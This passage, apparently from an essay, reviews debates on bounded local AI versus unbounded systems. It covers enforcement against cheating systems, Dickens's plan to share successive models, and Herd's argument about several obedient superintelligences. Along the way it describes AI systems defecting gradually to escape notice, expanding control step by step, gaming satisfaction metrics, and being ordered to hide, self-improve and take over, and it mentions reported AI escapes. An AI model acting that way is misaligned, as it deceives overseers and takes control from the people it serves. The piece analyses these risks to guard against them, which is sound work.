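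The slower system is still growing, so it is in danger only if the faster one can use its size against it. Defensive technology can delay that danger. A system that can hold off an attacker ten times its size is safe for about 250 periods, and one that can hold off an attacker a hundred times its size is safe for about 500. How long that is depends on the length of a period, since 250 periods could mean 250 years if each lasts a year or about eight months if each lasts a day.

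Tang suggested that a selfish Mind might keep a fake garden, "maybe with plastic", and hope the others couldn't tell. plex answered that the others might notice, but nothing at the top would punish the cheat. Tang agreed that without a way to punish cheating, a Mind that saved resources by neglecting its garden would end up taking over.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose that whenever inspectors catch the faster system neglecting people, they take away a tenth of its resources:

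| How often inspectors catch the faster system | Its size relative to the slower one after 100 periods | After 500 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.5 | 96 |
| Once every 20 periods | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Once every 10 periods | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Catching the system that spends nothing on people about once every eleven periods is enough to cancel its advantage. Inspectors can therefore miss it most of the time, but someone has to pay them. Suppose ten systems start at the same size, nine of them spend money on people, and paying for enforcement reduces growth by a total of 0.9 percentage points. If the nine share the cost, each grows at 8.9% instead of 9%. If only one pays, it grows at 8.1%, and after 100 periods each of the other eight is more than twice its size. Each of the nine grows faster if another pays, so there may be no enforcement unless they agree on it beforehand.

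The other nine systems also can't wait too long to punish it. After about 240 periods, the unpunished system is as large as the other nine combined, and they may no longer be able to take anything from it.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that money spent on people brings no return. But a system that people trust might win more customers and allies and grow faster as a result, which is roughly what Tang argued next.

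### Would bounded AI pay better?

In the sequence Tang described, people would first align the systems they have now, such as the algorithms that choose what users see on social media. They would then use those systems to coordinate better, and the better-coordinated communities would build kamis. plex liked every step except the last, arguing that boundedness is "an unstable property" because a fairly powerful system with some say in its own development tends to seek more influence.

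plex also worried about AI that builds its successor. If developers use one version of Claude to build the next, they might accidentally remove some of what made the old one friendly, and the loss might be too subtle to notice until several versions later. The two agreed that people who can't align a recommendation algorithm shouldn't climb to the next rung.

Tang was less worried that somebody would build an unbounded system anyway. Tang thought that if everybody knew steerable, bounded AI gave better returns, building the other kind would seem as irresponsible as making Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, and investors would stay away. plex thought the premise was false, because a company makes more profit the less it restricts its AI. People gave up Freon because they had reasonably good replacements, switching was cheap and there was enough pressure. plex knew of no case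 in which people had held back a technology of anything like AI's economic and strategic importance.

Tang disputed the history, calling the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals like Freon, "technology-forcing". Tang said governments set a firm deadline before the alternatives were economically viable at scale, and the deadline made companies invest in them. plex replied that many AI companies would support such limits only in words, and that plenty of people would still tell an AI, "Please make me a billion-dollar company. Go do it yourself."

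If Tang is right about the order of events, that answers plex's point about replacements, but the comparison with Freon still has two weaknesses. First, fridge buyers didn't care which chemical kept their food cold, whereas the person who wants a billion-dollar company wants the freedom of action that a bounded system lacks. Second, secretly keeping an unbounded AI might give a country a decisive military advantage, while continuing to use Freon in secret would only have given it slightly cheaper fridges.

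The Protocol was also a binding agreement between governments, so it is better evidence that an AI treaty with deadlines could work than that investors will choose bounded systems on their own.

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht is sympathetic to decentralised approaches but expects market pressure against them. He points out that teams of humans and chess programs outplayed programs alone for only a short time, and that the leading developers are already building agents meant to work independently. Governments may also resist, since they would lose control over AI and worry about being beaten by a rival with one big centralised system.

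Leicht still thinks the approach is worth pursuing, even for people who care only about preventing catastrophes. Many scenarios in which AI goes catastrophically wrong include a collapse of political and economic institutions along the way, so stronger institutions should help.

### Is there time to learn?

In the debate on Doom Debates, Tang agreed with the safety-first view that AI could become vastly more capable than people and could improve itself very quickly. But Tang wouldn't put a probability on disaster, because nobody can see well enough inside current models to estimate one.

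Shapira asked whether countries should build an off switch into AI chips now, in case they need to stop. Tang returned to the Freon example, saying that telling the world to prepare to stop refrigeration would have been "a defensible policy position", but not a probable one. Tang preferred to measure the damage and develop an alternative, which for AI means models whose workings people can inspect. Tang mentioned a public bet that implied roughly even odds that developers would build top models without the current design within two years. Even if they do, those models might not be much easier to understand.

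Tang also said that if people knew of a safer design and failed to switch to it, "we're certainly doomed". Tang argues for more than technical safety, but the plan still needs a technical advance, as well as a political decision to use it.

Tang expects small, local disasters before any large one, and thinks societies can learn from them, as Taiwan learned from SARS before COVID. Shapira's main objection was that societies might not learn in time, since the United States had learned little from COVID in five years and there might be no second try with AI. OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 support both views a little, since the company strengthened its controls after the first but then had a second.

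### Cheating that is hard to see

Enforcement depends on someone noticing the cheating, and plex pointed out that systems can defect gradually. They can move a little further towards unbounded behaviour each month, and finding out how far they have gone takes much more effort than hiding it.

An AI system could also expand its control without anyone plotting it. Suppose a town's flood system requests the number of free hospital beds so that it can plan evacuations, and the council agrees. The next winter it requests access to staff rotas, then permission to adjust them during storms, then permission to send out ambulances. Each request makes sense, so the council keeps agreeing, and three years later the system runs the emergency services. A pact against expansion would prevent this only if somebody recognised one of those small steps as an expansion.

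Tang's answer was to make people's preferences so visible that nobody could miss a system drifting away from them. Communities could have public dashboards showing, for instance, "polarization per minute". plex thought this would help for a while but would eventually run into Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to stop being useful once someone aims at them. If the town judges its flood system by residents' satisfaction, the system could raise its score by surveying mostly people on the hill. A more capable system would find tricks that nobody had thought to check for. plex said that good dashboards might keep people safe with much more capable AI than they could otherwise handle, but might not add many months of safety, because capabilities grow so fast.

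plex thought somebody might have to solve moral philosophy before there could be measures that no system could game. Tang replied that solving it is hard only if the answer has to cover everyone, and that working out what is right for one small community is fairly easy.

plex's worry then was that every community could get its own answer right and the whole could still go wrong. Ten towns might each build a sensible flood wall, and between them send all the water to an eleventh. Tang agreed that people would have to reason again at the next level up, and cited Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. plex found this "not implausible" but couldn't see what would keep the larger system from decaying.

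This part of the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Civic AI proposes "treaties over hierarchies", so that bounded systems can cooperate without one of them ruling the rest. But a treaty that protects the eleventh town has to let somebody stop the other ten from building. A treaty that can do this even against a powerful, unwilling system provides much of the top-level enforcement plex was asking for.

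### What Tang and plex agreed on

When plex asked what would stop people from losing influence until they could no longer sustain themselves, Tang answered that "We, the People" are already the superintelligence we need. Tang said AI should act like a team coach, loyal to people's relationships and their ability to work together, rather than obey one person or an average of everyone. plex still suspected that the result would become alien and horrifying to people alive today, but wondered whether Tang was describing a way to reach a solution rather than the final one.

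That brought their views much closer. Tang said that if people found they couldn't safely build anything more powerful, a well-coordinated humanity "would stop there instead of committing suicide". plex called this a win condition, or at least vastly better than the present situation. Both also wanted something stable at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves people plenty of freedom below it.

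They thought Tang's methods could be useful well before then. The tools that helped people in Taiwan find common ground might help people decide what they want from very powerful AI, or help alignment researchers understand one another, since they often use the same words for different things. Tang added that a safety policy lasts longer if it brings benefits along the way. Reinforcing cockpit doors before September 11 would have been expensive, and even if it had worked, people would have seen only that nothing happened.

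In a later comment, plex still expected that people would need a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability before they build strong AI agents. But plex called Tang's work "among the most useful approaches I've seen people take", because better coordination makes people more likely to find such a theory or a way around the problem. So plex doubts that bounded local AI can be a permanent arrangement, but thinks it could help the world reach a better one.

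### Giving everyone the next model

The growth example suggests another approach, which is to stop any system from getting far ahead in the first place. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketches how the gradual sharing he had already suggested might work:

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a slightly better AI, but not one that could defeat all the existing ones combined.
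3. Give everyone the better AI, and repeat.

If the leading developer kept a new model for itself at the third step, it would risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world. This would democratise the use of AI but not its governance.

The more computing power the developer owns, the smaller the steps between models must be for everyone else to withstand the newest one. Suppose the developer has 10% of the world's computing power, everyone else has 90%, and strength is computing power multiplied by the quality of the AI. The developer's new model would have to be more than nine times as good as the old one to beat everyone else combined. If the developer has 40%, a model just over 1.5 times as good is enough. If the assistants all run in the developer's data centres, the developer can also switch them off before the conflict begins.

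Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of solving the problem of a developer refusing to share. Even then, he doubts that it would prevent catastrophic misuse if attacking turns out to be easier than defending. Many superintelligences with different goals might also make terrible threats against one another and carry them out. He also thinks the plan would do nothing for factory-farmed chickens, because they wouldn't have assistants of their own.

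He would much prefer a pause, and doubts that sharing would be any easier to arrange. Developers would still have to advance slowly and not let AI rapidly improve itself, so governments would need a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down anyone who broke the rules. This seems right, and sharing may be even harder to police. Under a pause, any large training run breaks the rule, whereas under Dickens's plan inspectors have to judge whether each new model is a small enough step. Tang's resource caps also depend on how well inspectors can check them.

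### Several obedient superintelligences

Suppose the sharing worked, and many people had superintelligences that obeyed them. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), argues that this arrangement might not last, because any owner could tell their AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks whoever tried this first would probably win, so the owners would face a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Decent owners would hesitate to give the order, so the worst owners would move first.

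As with Casper's reckless developers, the danger grows with the number of owners. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of getting through twenty years without an attack is about 37% with five owners and almost zero with fifty. The 1% is invented, and an attack could fail, but the growing risk is a reason to doubt that more superintelligences would mean more safety.

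One reader objected that if the first attack wins so easily, a well-meaning group could also move first and stop anyone else from building a rival. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but feared that good people would delay until acting had become much bloodier. He also considered the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. After the discussion, he thought a handful of superintelligences under different governments might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. He hoped the first groups to control such systems would declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely.

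Tang's proposal avoids part of this problem because a kami isn't meant to be a superintelligence. A flood-warning system with a cap on its computing power can't secretly build a robot army, as long as the cap holds. The danger comes from systems without a cap. In the project's FAQ on Civic AI, Tang's team assumes that somebody will try to build an unbounded superintelligence, and calls its own approach "partial protection". The team argues that relying on one AI system with one kill switch creates a single point of failure, while an attacker facing thousands of different local systems would have to defeat them separately.

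That argument is a good one if the attacker depends on finding a weakness that every town shares, but it is less helpful if the attacker is strong enough to defeat each town in turn. The systems would also have to be different in more than name. Training a capable model is expensive, so most towns would probably adapt one of a few free models, and a flaw in a popular one could disable hundreds of flood-warning systems at once.
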